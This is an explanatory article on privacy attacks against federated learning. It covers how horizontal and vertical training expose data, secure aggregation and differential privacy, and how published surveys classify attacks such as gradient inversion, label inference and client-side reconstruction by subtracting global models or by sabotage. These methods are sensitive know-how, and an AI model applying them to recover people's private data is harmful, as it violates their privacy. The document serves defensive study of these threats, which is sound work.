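# Privacy attacks on federated learning, classified by adversary, phase, exposed information and auxiliary data

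## How collaborative training works and what it exposes

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with several holders. Each holder computes something from its own records and sends only the result. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. What people type on a phone is better training material for a keyboard's word predictor than Wikipedia is, but it includes passwords and private messages that few people would want in a company's data centre. Banks and hospitals later adopted the method for records that privacy law prevents them from pooling.

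The values that participants exchange are computed from private data, so they can reveal information about it. A privacy attack on federated learning is an attempt to infer the data from those values. Researchers classify these attacks by who the adversary is, when the attack runs, which exposed value it uses and what the adversary must know beforehand. All of this depends on who sends what to whom, which differs between the two main forms of federated learning. In horizontal federated learning, the participants hold the same kind of information about different people, as several hospitals do. In vertical federated learning, they hold different information about the same people, as a bank and a hospital in one town might.

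### One round of horizontal training

A model is a function with a long list of adjustable numbers, called its parameters and written w. A loss function measures how wrong the model's predictions are on some records. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, with step size η.

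In the federated version, a server holds the current parameters wₜ and starts each round by sending them to a selection of the participants, called clients. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) says the server usually selects hundreds to thousands of clients when they are phones, and five to ten when they are organisations. Each client trains on its own data and returns an update. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more records, and the next round starts from the new parameters.

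How much training a client does before it reports back separates the two standard protocols. In FedSGD, client k computes a single gradient over its nₖ records and sends that. With Fₖ for the average loss on client k's data and n for the number of records across all participating clients:

gₖ = ∇Fₖ(wₜ)

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

The weighted sum is exactly the gradient a data centre would get from the pooled records, so nothing is lost by keeping them apart. The trouble is the number of rounds, since phones have slow and unreliable connections. McMahan and colleagues therefore proposed FedAvg, in which a client splits its data into batches of size B, goes through all of them E times, and takes a step after every batch b:

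wₖ ← wₖ − η ∇ℓ(wₖ; b)

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ

Here ℓ is the loss on one batch and wₖ is the client's local copy of the model, which starts the round equal to wₜ. A client with 600 records, batches of 10 and five passes takes 300 steps before it sends anything. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, taking many local steps per round cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. FedSGD is the special case in which the client makes one pass and treats its whole local dataset as a single batch.

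Some systems send the finished local model and others send the change Δwₖ = wₖ − wₜ, the form used in *FastSecAgg* (2020). For privacy the choice makes no difference, because the server knows wₜ and can convert one into the other. The number of local steps matters a good deal more. A FedSGD update is one gradient, taken at a point the server knows. A FedAvg update is a sum of many:

Δwₖ = −η (∇ℓ(wₜ; b₁) + ∇ℓ(w′; b₂) + ∇ℓ(w″; b₃) + …)

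The server has wₜ but none of the intermediate points w′, w″ and so on, and it never receives the terms separately. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues count this as a privacy benefit of FedAvg, though attackers have reconstructed training data from updates with varying fidelity.

In the plain protocol, the server sees each client's individual update in every round. With some models, the link between an update and private data is easy to see. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, consider a word predictor that has at least one parameter for each word in its vocabulary. The gradient for that parameter is non-zero only if the word occurred in the client's text, so anyone who sees the update can use its non-zero entries to list the words the person typed. McMahan and colleagues had already noted much the same thing in a footnote.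 Their general defence was that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will usually contain much less. That is true, but it only sets an upper limit, and the word list shows that an update can come close to it.

The server also sends the new global model to the clients it selects for the next round. This model depends on every participant's data because it incorporates the average of their updates. A client that keeps two successive models can subtract one from the other to obtain that round's combined update. If it was one of only two participants, it can then remove its own share to recover the other client's update. *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning* (Hayashitani, Mori and Teranishi, 2024) adds a third observer, an outsider eavesdropping on the traffic, whom ordinary encryption is enough to stop.

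### One round of vertical training

Vertical training typically joins organisations from different industries. In *Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), three of whom worked at the Chinese bank WeBank, give the example of the bank building credit-risk models of its business customers with an invoice agency. The label-holding party has the outcomes that the model should predict, such as which firms defaulted, and often some features of its own. The feature-holding party contributes more features of the same firms. Much of the literature calls these the active party and the passive party, respectively.

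Before training, the parties have to find the records they have in common. They use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals the shared identifiers without disclosing the others. Each side still learns that the people on the shared list are also known to its partner, which is sensitive if the partner is a clinic. Hayashitani and colleagues rate this leak of identities as a high threat and describe a remedy in which a party adds dummy identifiers to its list.

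Kang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning*, lay out the round that follows for two parties, A with the labels and B with features only. Party B feeds its features xᴮ through its own part of the model, the bottom model fᴮ with parameters θᴮ, and sends A the output:

uᴮ = fᴮ(xᴮ; θᴮ)

Party A combines uᴮ with the output of its own bottom model, if it has one, and passes the result through a top model that produces predictions. It compares these with the true labels to get the loss L, updates the top model, and works out how the loss would change if B's output changed. That gradient is what it returns:

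dᴮ = ∂L/∂uᴮ

Party B cannot compute the loss itself, but dᴮ is all it needs. By the chain rule, the gradient for its own parameters is the sum over the records i in the batch

∇θᴮ = Σᵢ dᵢᴮ · ∂uᵢᴮ/∂θᴮ

and B takes its step. The cycle repeats with the next batch.

In this plain form, A sees uᴮ, which contains a row of numbers for each person in the batch. These numbers aren't human-readable, but the only private data they depend on is that person's features. B sees dᴮ, which also has one row per person and depends on the labels through the loss. For a yes-or-no task, Kang and colleagues write dᴮ as the product of p − y and a second factor, where p is the predicted probability of "yes" and y is the true label, 1 or 0. Both messages keep each person's numbers in a separate row, whereas a horizontal update combines all of a client's records in one vector.

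Kang and colleagues use the term privacy vulnerability for any information that depends on a data owner's private data and is exposed to the adversary. This includes more than the messages. Although B's bottom model stays on B's computers, it is a privacy vulnerability for A because every step of its training used a gradient computed from A's labels.

Exposure also lasts longer in the vertical form, because each party keeps only its own piece of the model and the parties must cooperate on every prediction. In the horizontal form, each client ends up with the whole model and can make predictions alone. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that assesses a new applicant by asking a maker of wearable devices and a healthcare centre for their model outputs for that person. The insurer does not have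 to tell either of them what it is predicting, though both took part in training.

### What an attacker may want to learn

Reconstruction means recovering the data itself, such as a photo from somebody's phone or a message they typed. In vertical training, it can mean working out a patient's blood pressure from the numbers a clinic sent.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. The answer can reveal sensitive information about a person. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that someone took part reveals that they have the disease. NIST also notes that attackers use membership tests as a step in extracting data.

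Property inference means learning something about a dataset as a whole, such as the fraction of its records that have a sensitive attribute. A hospital in a federation might not want the other members to know what share of its patients are addicted to opioids, even if no one could identify a patient from that figure.

Label inference matters most in vertical training, where only one party has the labels. A shop that supplies purchase histories to a bank's credit model might try to find out which of its customers have defaulted on a loan. Kang and colleagues observe that labels in finance and advertising can be sensitive information about users or a valuable asset of the company that holds them.

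### Secure aggregation

In horizontal training, the server needs only the total of the clients' updates. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that give the server that total and nothing else. In Bonawitz and colleagues' version, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 8 and 11, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. Clients 1 and 2 agree on the number 30, clients 1 and 3 on 62, and clients 2 and 3 on 17. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the number to its value and the other subtracts it. Client 1 sends 5 + 30 + 62 = 97. Client 2 sends 8 − 30 + 17 = −5, which wraps around to 95, and client 3 sends 11 − 62 − 17 = −68, which wraps around to 32. Each number sent looks random to the server, but together they add up to 224, which wraps around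 to 24, the sum of the original values.

The real protocol is more complicated, mostly because some clients drop out partway through and leave masks that no longer cancel. Each client therefore gives the others shares of the secrets behind its masks, so that if enough clients remain, they can help the server remove the uncancelled masks. Another mask on each update prevents the server from unmasking a client by wrongly treating it as absent. For 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, the protocol sends 1.73 times as much data as the unmasked updates alone, and it tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients.

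Secure aggregation hides each individual update from the server. In the keyboard example, the server still learns that somebody typed a given word, but not who typed it. The exact sum can still be analysed, and so can the model that everyone receives. The protection also depends on how the server behaves. Phones cannot independently check each other's identity, so the server relays their keys, and Bonawitz and colleagues accept that an actively malicious server could put itself between the phones.

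Liu and colleagues describe how the parties in vertical training can exchange uᴮ and dᴮ under homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. A third party often handles decryption.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a result, however they analyse it, by making the result partly random. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one record, or only in one person's records. A randomised procedure M satisfies the definition with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for every set S of possible results,

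P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Differential privacy means that any output would have been almost as likely without your data. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the two probabilities can differ, and δ is a small allowance for failure, which NIST explains as the probability that information leaks by accident. With δ at zero, the probabilities can differ by a factor of up to 2.7 at ε = 1, 7.4 at ε = 2 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. An observer who starts out undecided about whether your record was in the data can then become at most 73% sure that it was at ε = 1, 88% sure at ε = 2 and 99.995% sure at ε = 10.

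Those are worst cases, and in practice people accept fairly large values of ε. In the Google talk *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu gives the convention that ε = 10 is reasonable and ε = 1 is strong. The 2020 US census release used 19.61, according to NIST, which adds that the privacy obtained in practice is hard to estimate. An ε also means little unless we know whether D and D′ differ by one record or one person, which NIST calls the *unit of privacy*. For someone with a thousand messages on a phone, a guarantee for one message is much weaker than a guarantee for all of them.

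The usual way to provide differential privacy in federated learning is to shrink any client's update that exceeds a fixed length, so that no client can move the average very far, and then add random noise. Whom this protects against depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it after collecting the updates, the guarantee holds against other clients and anyone else who gets the model, but the server has already seen the updates without noise. If each client adds enough noise before sending its update, the guarantee also holds against the server, but the model is less accurate. A common compromise is to add noise to the released model and use secure aggregation to hide individual updates from the server. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes Google's use of this combination for its phone keyboard.

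The guarantee applies directly to membership inference and reconstruction. It offers little protection against property inference, because adding or removing one record hardly changes the properties of a whole dataset. NIST cites several papers that report negative results on using it against such attacks.

### Where companies use it

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented case. In *Synthetic and federated*, Xu and Zhang (2025) report that all Gboard production language models trained on user data now combine federated learning with differential privacy, and have replaced every older model that used federated learning alone. They describe a system with a trusted server and user-level privacy guarantees. Gboard has used federated learning since 2017 and, by Xu's account, has had formal privacy guarantees since 2022.

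Apple has applied the same combination to its virtual assistant, which must choose an app when somebody asks for music without naming one. In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) state that federated learning "on its own does not provide privacy", because the updates can reveal information about the training data. Before training on devices, they simulated the system on about 788,000 data points with ε = 2. A model trained conventionally on the same data chose the right app 85.6% of the time. The private federated model reached 85.2% with 10,000 devices per round and 83% with 1,000, a gap they attribute to both fewer passes over the data and the noise.

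## How the classification scheme is built

A privacy attack works only under certain conditions. The adversary must be in the right position, see the right value and often have some data of its own. Kang and colleagues recorded these conditions for eight published attacks on vertical federated learning:

| Attack | Threat model | Algorithm | Privacy vulnerability | Classes | Phase | Auxiliary requirement |
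|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct label inference | T1 | Hetero neural network | dᴮ | 2 or more | Training | – |
| Norm scoring | T1 | Split neural network | dᴮ | 2 | Training | – |
| Direction scoring | T1 | Split neural network | dᴮ | 2 | Training | – |
| Residual reconstruction | T1 | Logistic regression | ∇θᴮ | 2 | Training | – |
| Gradient inversion | T1 | Hetero neural network | ∇θᴮ | 2 or more | Training | – |
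| Model completion | T1 | Hetero neural network | θᴮ | 2 or more | Inference | A few labelled records |
| Reverse multiplication | T2 | Logistic regression | dᴬ | – | Training | – |
| Model inversion | T2 | Split neural network | hᴬ | – | Inference | Some labelled records |

As before, party A has the labels, party B has only features, and dᴮ is the gradient that A returns to B. B's bottom model has parameters θᴮ, with gradient ∇θᴮ. The gradient for the output of A's bottom model is dᴬ, and A's top model, hᴬ, makes the predictions.

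### The three threat models

A threat model sets out who the adversary is, what it wants and what it can do. The two parties have three sets of private data between them, and each set could be a target:

- **T1:** the feature-holding party tries to recover the other party's labels.
- **T2:** the label-holding party tries to recover the other party's features.
- **T3:** the feature-holding party tries to recover the label-holding party's features.

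In all three, the adversary is honest-but-curious. Unless they say otherwise, Kang and colleagues also assume that both parties know the structure of the models, the shape of the inputs and the number of classes.

They regard T3 as valid but impractical and leave it out of their experiments, so they did not test that judgement. During training, B receives only dᴮ from A, and they consider it extremely hard to work out A's features from that. But the gradient does depend on those features, because A uses them to make the prediction that goes into it. By their own definition, then, dᴮ is a privacy vulnerability under T3 too.

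### What the other columns record

The algorithm column gives the type of joint model. In vertical logistic regression, which is common in finance, each party computes a weighted sum of its features. A adds the two sums and converts the total into a probability. In a hetero neural network, each party has a neural network as its bottom model, and A has another on top. In a split neural network, A has no bottom model and works only from B's output.

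This column shows where each attack was first applied, but the attack may also work elsewhere. For example, norm scoring came from work on split neural networks, but Kang and colleagues ran it on all three types.

The vulnerability column shows a defender which value to protect. Three of its entries, dᴮ, ∇θᴮ and θᴮ, are linked, because B computes ∇θᴮ from dᴮ and uses ∇θᴮ to update θᴮ. If A adds noise to dᴮ, the noise carries through to the other two. Encrypting dᴮ may not protect all three, because B may still receive ∇θᴮ in readable form, and residual reconstruction needs only ∇θᴮ.

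Some entries are incomplete. For model inversion, the table lists only the top model hᴬ, although the attack works backwards from uᴮ, the output that B sends for each person. In their experimental setup, Kang and colleagues list uᴮ and both of A's models as the vulnerability. Someone who relied on the table alone could overlook uᴮ, which carries the features.

The number of classes is the number of values a label can take. "Defaulted" and "repaid" are two classes, and an image classifier might have ten. Three of the label attacks work only when there are two classes. The column is empty for attacks on features, which don't try to recover a label.

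The phase is either training or inference, where inference means using the finished model to make predictions. Model completion counts as an inference-phase attack because B uses it to label new records, even though B obtained the bottom model the attack needs during training.

Auxiliary requirements are things the adversary needs in addition to the exposed value. Six of the eight cells in this column are empty, but two of those six attacks need something more. In direction scoring, B must already know the gradient of one "yes" record, because it compares each record's gradient with that one. Direct label inference works only if A's top model is a fixed softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Kang and colleagues mention both conditions when describing the attacks, and a stricter version of the table would include both in this column.

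### Measuring leakage as a gain in knowledge

Suppose 95% of a bank's customers repay their loans. Anyone who guesses "repaid" every time will be right 95% of the time without attacking anything. To allow for this, Kang and colleagues define privacy leakage as the difference between what the adversary knows about the private data after the attack and what it knew before:

leakage = H( M_posterior(algorithm, D, ⟨W⟩, P, K), M_prior(D) )

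Here D is the private data, W is the privacy vulnerability, P is the protection applied to it and K is the attack. The angle brackets mean that the adversary sees W only in its protected form. M measures the adversary's knowledge, and H compares the two measurements. The labels "prior" and "posterior" are swapped in the published formula, although the text beside it explains them correctly.

For most label attacks, they measure knowledge by the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen "yes" record above a randomly chosen "no" record. Leakage is the attack's AUC minus that of a baseline classifier. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, so an attack with an AUC of 0.9 leaks 40 percentage points relative to that baseline. On their scale for rating protections, leakage of up to 5 percentage points gets the top score of 5, and leakage above 25 percentage points gets zero.

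Model completion needs a different baseline, because the adversary starts with some labelled records and could train a model on those alone. If B labels 80% of new records correctly with the attack and 72% with a model trained only on its own records, the leakage is 8 percentage points. The 72% accuracy is still a problem for the people whose labels B can predict, but it did not come from the federation. An adversary with many labelled records can therefore predict labels accurately even when the measured leakage is small.

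For model inversion, Kang and colleagues report the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how closely the reconstructed image resembles the original. They don't subtract the resemblance an adversary could have achieved without the attack. Their test images are pictures of clothing, and an adversary with its own examples could already draw a plausible shirt. The score therefore doesn't strictly fit their definition and isn't comparable with the figures for labels.

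### Extending the scheme to horizontal training

The same columns work for horizontal training, but their entries differ. The adversary may be the server, another client or an outsider, and it may want to reconstruct records, test membership or learn a property of the whole dataset. Horizontal training also needs a column for the adversary's behavior, because much of the research concerns servers that break the protocol. Kang and colleagues did not need this column because every adversary in their scheme is honest-but-curious.

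How the client trained usually matters more than the number of classes. *SoK* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025), a review of 107 publications on gradient inversion, finds that attacks that search for data matching the client's gradients are most dangerous under FedSGD with small batches and ResNet image models. A table for horizontal federated learning should therefore record the batch size and the number of local steps.

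In the keyboard attack, the server reads a person's words from the non-zero entries of an update. This attack is simple enough to code in full.

| Column | Entry for the word-list attack |
|---|---|
| Adversary and victim | The server and one client |
| Objective | The set of words in the client's text |
| Conduct | Honest-but-curious |
| Algorithm | FedSGD, on a word predictor with at least one parameter per word |
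| Privacy vulnerability | The client's individual update gₖ |
| Batch and local steps | All the client's records in one batch, one step |
| Phase | Training |
| Auxiliary requirement | The list that matches parameters to words |

The server normally has that list already, since it distributes the model. Secure aggregation would change the vulnerability from gₖ to the sum of all the updates. By the definition of leakage, the server gains most from rare words, such as the name of a disease, because it could have guessed that the client had typed "the".

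This coding also separates attacks that share a name. Gradient inversion began as a way for the server in horizontal training to recover a client's images from the client's update. In Kang and colleagues' table, the feature-holding party uses it to recover labels from the gradient of its own bottom model. In both cases the adversary searches for private values that would have produced the gradient it sees, but the adversary, target, exposed value and defence all differ.

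### Other published classifications

Several surveys sort attacks by when they happen. *Federated Learning Attacks and Defenses* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2022) starts with three phases from a survey led by another Liu: auditing of data and behaviour, training, and predicting. It drops the auditing phase because most attacks happen in the other two, and adds the attacker's role (participant, server or outsider) and the property the attack violates (confidentiality, integrity or availability). The violated property separates privacy attacks from poisoning, in which someone tampers with data or parameters to spoil the model, but it doesn't distinguish between types of privacy attack, because inference and reconstruction both violate confidentiality.

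*Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) classifies attacks by whether the adversary is an insider or an outsider, whether it is honest-but-curious or malicious, and whether it attacks during training or inference. It also records whether an attack needs one round or several, whether it needs auxiliary knowledge, and whether it suits a federation of a few businesses or one of many consumers. According to the paper, either a participant or the server can infer membership or group properties, but this requires several rounds and auxiliary knowledge. Only the server can reconstruct training inputs and labels, which it can do in one round without auxiliary knowledge.

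They consider all of these attacks unsuited to consumer federations, partly because an attacking phone would seldom be selected often enough. That is a good reason to worry less about other participants, but a weak one for the server, which takes part in every round and, by their own account, may need only one round to carry out an attack.

Their entry for reconstruction also shows the risk of giving one entry to a whole type of attack. "No auxiliary knowledge" is wrong for later reconstruction attacks that use generative models to produce realistic images. Carletti and colleagues note in *SoK* that the attacker needs a surrogate dataset, meaning data that resembles the client's, to train such a model. Kang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each attack its own row.

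In *Dealing Doubt*, Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024) sort gradient inversion attacks by the attacker's conduct, into attacks by an honest-but-curious server, a malicious server and a malicious client. They chose these groups because earlier surveys had concentrated on honest-but-curious servers, whose attacks aggregation and large batches can often defeat. A malicious participant can single out one record's gradient from a batch and get around secure aggregation. The scheme has no group for an honest-but-curious client, such as one that subtracts successive global models to learn about other clients' updates.

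*SoK* (Carletti et al.) distinguishes eight threat models for gradient inversion by what the adversary can do and what it knows. The adversary is mainly the server. A passive server follows the protocol but may use auxiliary knowledge to improve its reconstructions, while an active server may interfere with training, for instance by altering the model it sends out. An active server that also has surrogate data can carry out more powerful attacks. In threat models A to E, attacks aim only to approximate the client's data. Attacks that search for matching data do best under D and E.

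One of these threat models is very close to the one that Carletti, Foggia and colleagues use in *GUIDE* (2025), a paper on improving reconstructed images. There the server follows the protocol and knows:

- the shared model and its starting parameters;
- the updates that clients send;
- the task, such as recognising faces;
- the type and structure of the data, including image resolution;
- the learning rate, the batch size and the number of local steps;
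- a surrogate dataset that resembles the victim's data but need not overlap with it.

In Kang and colleagues' scheme, the updates would go in the vulnerability column and most of the rest under auxiliary requirements. The surrogate dataset is the hardest item to assume the server has, because the server gets the first two items by running the training but has to find similar data elsewhere.

An adversary's conduct and knowledge can vary independently. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) includes two attacks in which the server alters the model's biases, one with an auxiliary batch of data and one without. In *No More Guessing* (2026), the malicious server can change the model's parameters but not its architecture. It has no auxiliary dataset and knows only the range of values that each input feature can take. Shi and colleagues' scheme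 would put all three attacks under "malicious server".

The scheme should also record whether the adversary can change the model's architecture. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) records whether each active attack adds to or rearranges the model's layers. Participants can easily notice such a change because they agree on the architecture beforehand, but altered parameters can be harder to spot.

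In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues selected 217 papers and gave separate taxonomies for security and privacy, each covering attacks and defences. By their count, fewer than half of the surveys they compared had any structured taxonomy of attacks or defences.

| Classification | Attacks covered | Main divisions | Question it helps to answer |
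|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Privacy attacks on vertical training | Threat model, algorithm, vulnerability, classes, phase, auxiliary requirement | What does this particular attack need? |
| Liu's three-phase survey | Privacy and security attacks | Auditing, training, predicting | At what stage should we expect it? |
| Chen and colleagues | Privacy and security attacks | Phase, attacker's role, property violated | Who could do it, and what would it harm? |
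| Lyu and colleagues | Privacy and security attacks, mainly by insiders | Insider or outsider, phase, conduct | What kinds of adversary does a system face? |
| Shi and colleagues | Gradient inversion | Honest-but-curious server, malicious server, malicious client | Does the attacker break the protocol? |
| Carletti and colleagues, *SoK* | Gradient inversion | Eight combinations of capability and knowledge | What can the server do, and what does it know? |
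| Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues | Privacy and security attacks | Separate taxonomies for security and privacy | Does it threaten the model or the data? |

### Where the classifications disagree

In 2017, Hitaj and colleagues published an attack in which one participant trains a generative model during federated training to produce typical examples of a class of data that belongs to someone else. Lyu and colleagues call this an active attack by a malicious participant and classify it as inferring class representatives, because it produces typical examples rather than recovering the actual training records. Chen and colleagues classify it as reconstruction. Shi and colleagues cite it among the classic optimisation methods, apart from the attacks by malicious clients. Of the three, only Lyu and colleagues make it clear that a dishonest participant could carry out this attack.

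The phase can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a client examines a half-trained global model to test whether someone's record was in the training data. Lyu and colleagues would count this as a training-phase attack. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker can treat a partly trained model as ready for use and begin prediction-phase attacks early, so under their scheme the same test could count as a prediction-phase attack.

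Even the line between honest-but-curious and malicious is not always clear. Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the clients' updates in each round, but the server may also have records of how often each client took part. In a 2021 attack by Lam and colleagues, the server uses those records to work out who contributed to which sum, and then recovers the individual updates. Shi and colleagues class the server in this attack as malicious, and mention both delayed parameter updates and the use of participation records. A server that delayed nothing and only analysed its records would be honest-but-curious by Lyu and colleagues' definition, with the participation records as its auxiliary information.

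## Who the adversary is and what it can see

Adversaries differ in their position, which determines what they can see, and in whether they only observe or also interfere. *Inverting Gradients* (2020), on recovering images from updates, distinguishes the two. Its honest-but-curious server may store and analyse each user's updates separately, but may not interfere with training. Other papers are less careful. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), for example, counts honest-but-curious servers and clients as kinds of "malicious participant", though neither breaks the protocol.

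The table gives the main positions in horizontal training. Only a malicious adversary uses the last column to depart from the protocol.

| Position | Sees in the plain protocol | Sees with secure aggregation | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Each client's update, the global model, who took part | The sum of the updates, the global model, who took part | The model it sends out, the choice of clients, the way it combines updates |
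| Client | Its own data and update, the global model in rounds it joins | The same | Its own data and update |
| Eavesdropper on a client's connection | The global model and that client's update, unless encryption hides them | The global model and a masked update, unless encryption hides them | Nothing, if it only listens |
| User of the finished model | The final parameters, or only predictions | The same | The inputs it submits |
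| Colluding clients | The global model and all their own updates | The same | Their own data and updates, in concert |
| Server colluding with clients | Each client's update | The sum of the updates from clients outside the group | Whatever the server and those clients can change |

Secure aggregation greatly reduces what the server can see, but a client still receives each new global model. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) therefore leave cryptographic defences out of *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, their study of attacks by clients. Under secure aggregation, a client that joins every round sees almost the same information as the server. The client has a slight advantage, because it can subtract its own update from the sum.

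An eavesdropper needs to intercept a client's traffic in both directions, because a stolen update is of little use without the global model that the server sent just before it. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) reports that an attack on a medical image failed unless it started from the current global model. In *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) assume that encryption protects every connection between client and server.

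Someone who has only the finished model never sees the intermediate models, so they cannot subtract one from the next. They can study the final parameters or, if the operator offers the model as a service, its answers to chosen inputs.

The server sees the most, and a malicious one can also alter the model so that updates reveal more. Yue and colleagues consider a compromised server a somewhat unrealistic threat because operators usually run servers in controlled environments. A hostile client, they argue, is easier to introduce and harder to detect. This reasoning is sound for break-ins, but it doesn't apply when a client distrusts the company running the server.

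### What a client learns by subtraction

Under FedAvg, the subtraction of successive global models works as follows. Client 1 multiplies the change in the model by the total number of records n and takes away its own contribution:

Σₖ≠₁ nₖ Δwₖ = n (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ) − n₁ Δw₁

This leaves the sum of the other clients' updates, each weighted by its number of records. If there is only one other client, client 1 can divide by n₂ and obtain its update exactly:

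Δw₂ = [n (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ) − n₁ Δw₁] / n₂

In a round with two clients, suppose one parameter starts at 0.500 and ends at 0.565. Client 1 has 100 records and sent an update of 0.02, and client 2 has 300 records. The change of 0.065 times the 400 total records is 26. Client 1 contributed 100 × 0.02 = 2, so client 2 contributed 24, and its update was 24 / 300 = 0.08. By repeating this for every parameter, client 1 recovers the exact update that the server received from client 2. With a third client in the round, the 24 would be the combined contribution of the other two, and client 1 could not tell how much came from each.

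The calculation requires two consecutive global models, a plain weighted average and the value of n. A phone seldom receives two consecutive models because the server picks different phones each round, and even if it did, the remainder would combine hundreds of updates. A hospital that trains with a handful of others in every round easily obtains both models.

A client can also use the subtraction to sabotage training. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues show that a client that knows the sum of the others' updates can change the global model however it likes by sending an update that cancels theirs and adds the change it wants. The client must send this update before it sees the current round's sum, but near the end of training the updates are small and differ little between rounds, so the previous round's sum is a good estimate. According to their survey, the damage lasts only a few rounds.

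### Reconstructing other clients' data

The earliest well-known attack from this position, *Deep Models under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017), used a generative adversarial network rather than subtraction. Surveys classify this attack in conflicting ways. In a generative adversarial network, a generator learns to produce images that a second model accepts as real. Here the shared model served as the second model. As the shared model learned from the victim's data, the attacker's generator learned to produce images that the shared model assigned to the victim's class. The attacker also labelled the generated images as a different class and trained on them, which made the victim's later updates reveal more about what distinguished the real images.

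A typical example of a class shows what a person looks like if the class consists of that person's face, but a typical image from a class of dogs does not identify any particular dog. Differential privacy for individual records did not stop the attack from reconstructing typical images, because each one depends on many records.

*Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data* (Wilson, 2025) tests an attack by a client that follows the protocol throughout. The attacker takes the difference between two consecutive global models, treats it as the update of one large client that holds everybody's images, and applies gradient inversion to this averaged update. It leaves the contribution of its own images in the update so that it can check the result against them. If it does not know the total number of images or the learning rate, it can try different values and keep those that best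 recover its own images.

In the standard test, each client trained for three steps on 16 images. Wilson's attack produced recognisable pictures with two, four and eight clients, though quality declined as the number grew. With 16 clients, it recovered only some of the images well. Dividing the images unevenly between clients made almost no difference, because FedAvg gives every image the same weight. More local steps reduced the quality when there were many clients. Wilson traced this to the attack's approximation of all the clients as a single large one. Extra steps did not affect a version that simulated each client separately, but that version was told which labels belonged to which client, which a real attacker would not know.

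The conditions favour the attacker. Wilson assumes that each client reuses one small batch for all its local steps, that all clients use the same learning rate and that the attacker has already recovered the labels. The attack also ran after the first round, when updates are large. Some of the clearest pictures come from image generators trained on other data, which turn a blurred 32-by-32 reconstruction into a sharp photograph. One of the two methods is designed to match only the shape and general appearance of the original, so the fine detail in its pictures need not come from the victim's data.

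Yue and colleagues, from the same group at North Carolina State University, asked what the client gains by misbehaving. Their "maliciously curious client" acts alone, has no access to anyone else's data and faces an honest server. It knows the model, the number of clients and the batch size, and has an image model that it trained beforehand. In each round it does two things:

1. It computes the difference between consecutive global models and searches for images that would explain it. Since it does not know how the server combines updates, it tries several rules, such as an average and an approximate median.
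2. It sends a harmful update, for example its gradient with every sign reversed, random noise, or an update from deliberately mislabelled images.

Sabotage helps because a poorly trained model gives larger and more revealing gradients. Yue and colleagues derive an upper limit on the attacker's average pixel error when clients add noise of strength σ to their updates:

error ≤ min { O(ρ₀Δ + ρ₁σ + e₀), 2v/√d }

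Here Δ is the square root of the reduction in loss since training began, e₀ is the error at the start, v is the size of an image as a vector and d is its number of pixels. The factors ρ₀ and ρ₁ grow with the number of rounds. Sabotage slows training, which keeps Δ small and lowers the limit. Lowering the limit on the error does not prove that the error falls, so the argument depends on the experiments.

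These experiments used 10 clients, five local steps and batches of 100 images from the MNIST handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images. For a client that only observed, reconstruction generally became harder as training went on. All three forms of sabotage kept the reconstruction error lower, and reversing the signs tended to work best. Reversing the signs also cut the model's accuracy on MNIST from 81.4% to 48.1%, a drop that a server that monitors accuracy would very likely detect. Yue and colleagues therefore assume that an excluded attacker can rejoin under another identity.

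*Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective sabotage called PGLC. The attackers, about 20% of the clients in most tests, wait until the model is nearly trained. They build a local model that does badly on one chosen class and well on the rest, then steer the global model towards it over several rounds. An image of the chosen class then produces a very large gradient, while other images produce small ones. If an honest client trains on an image of that class, the image's gradient dominates the average, and the attackers can reconstruct the image from the change in the global model. They can't tell when this will happen, so they attempt a reconstruction every round.

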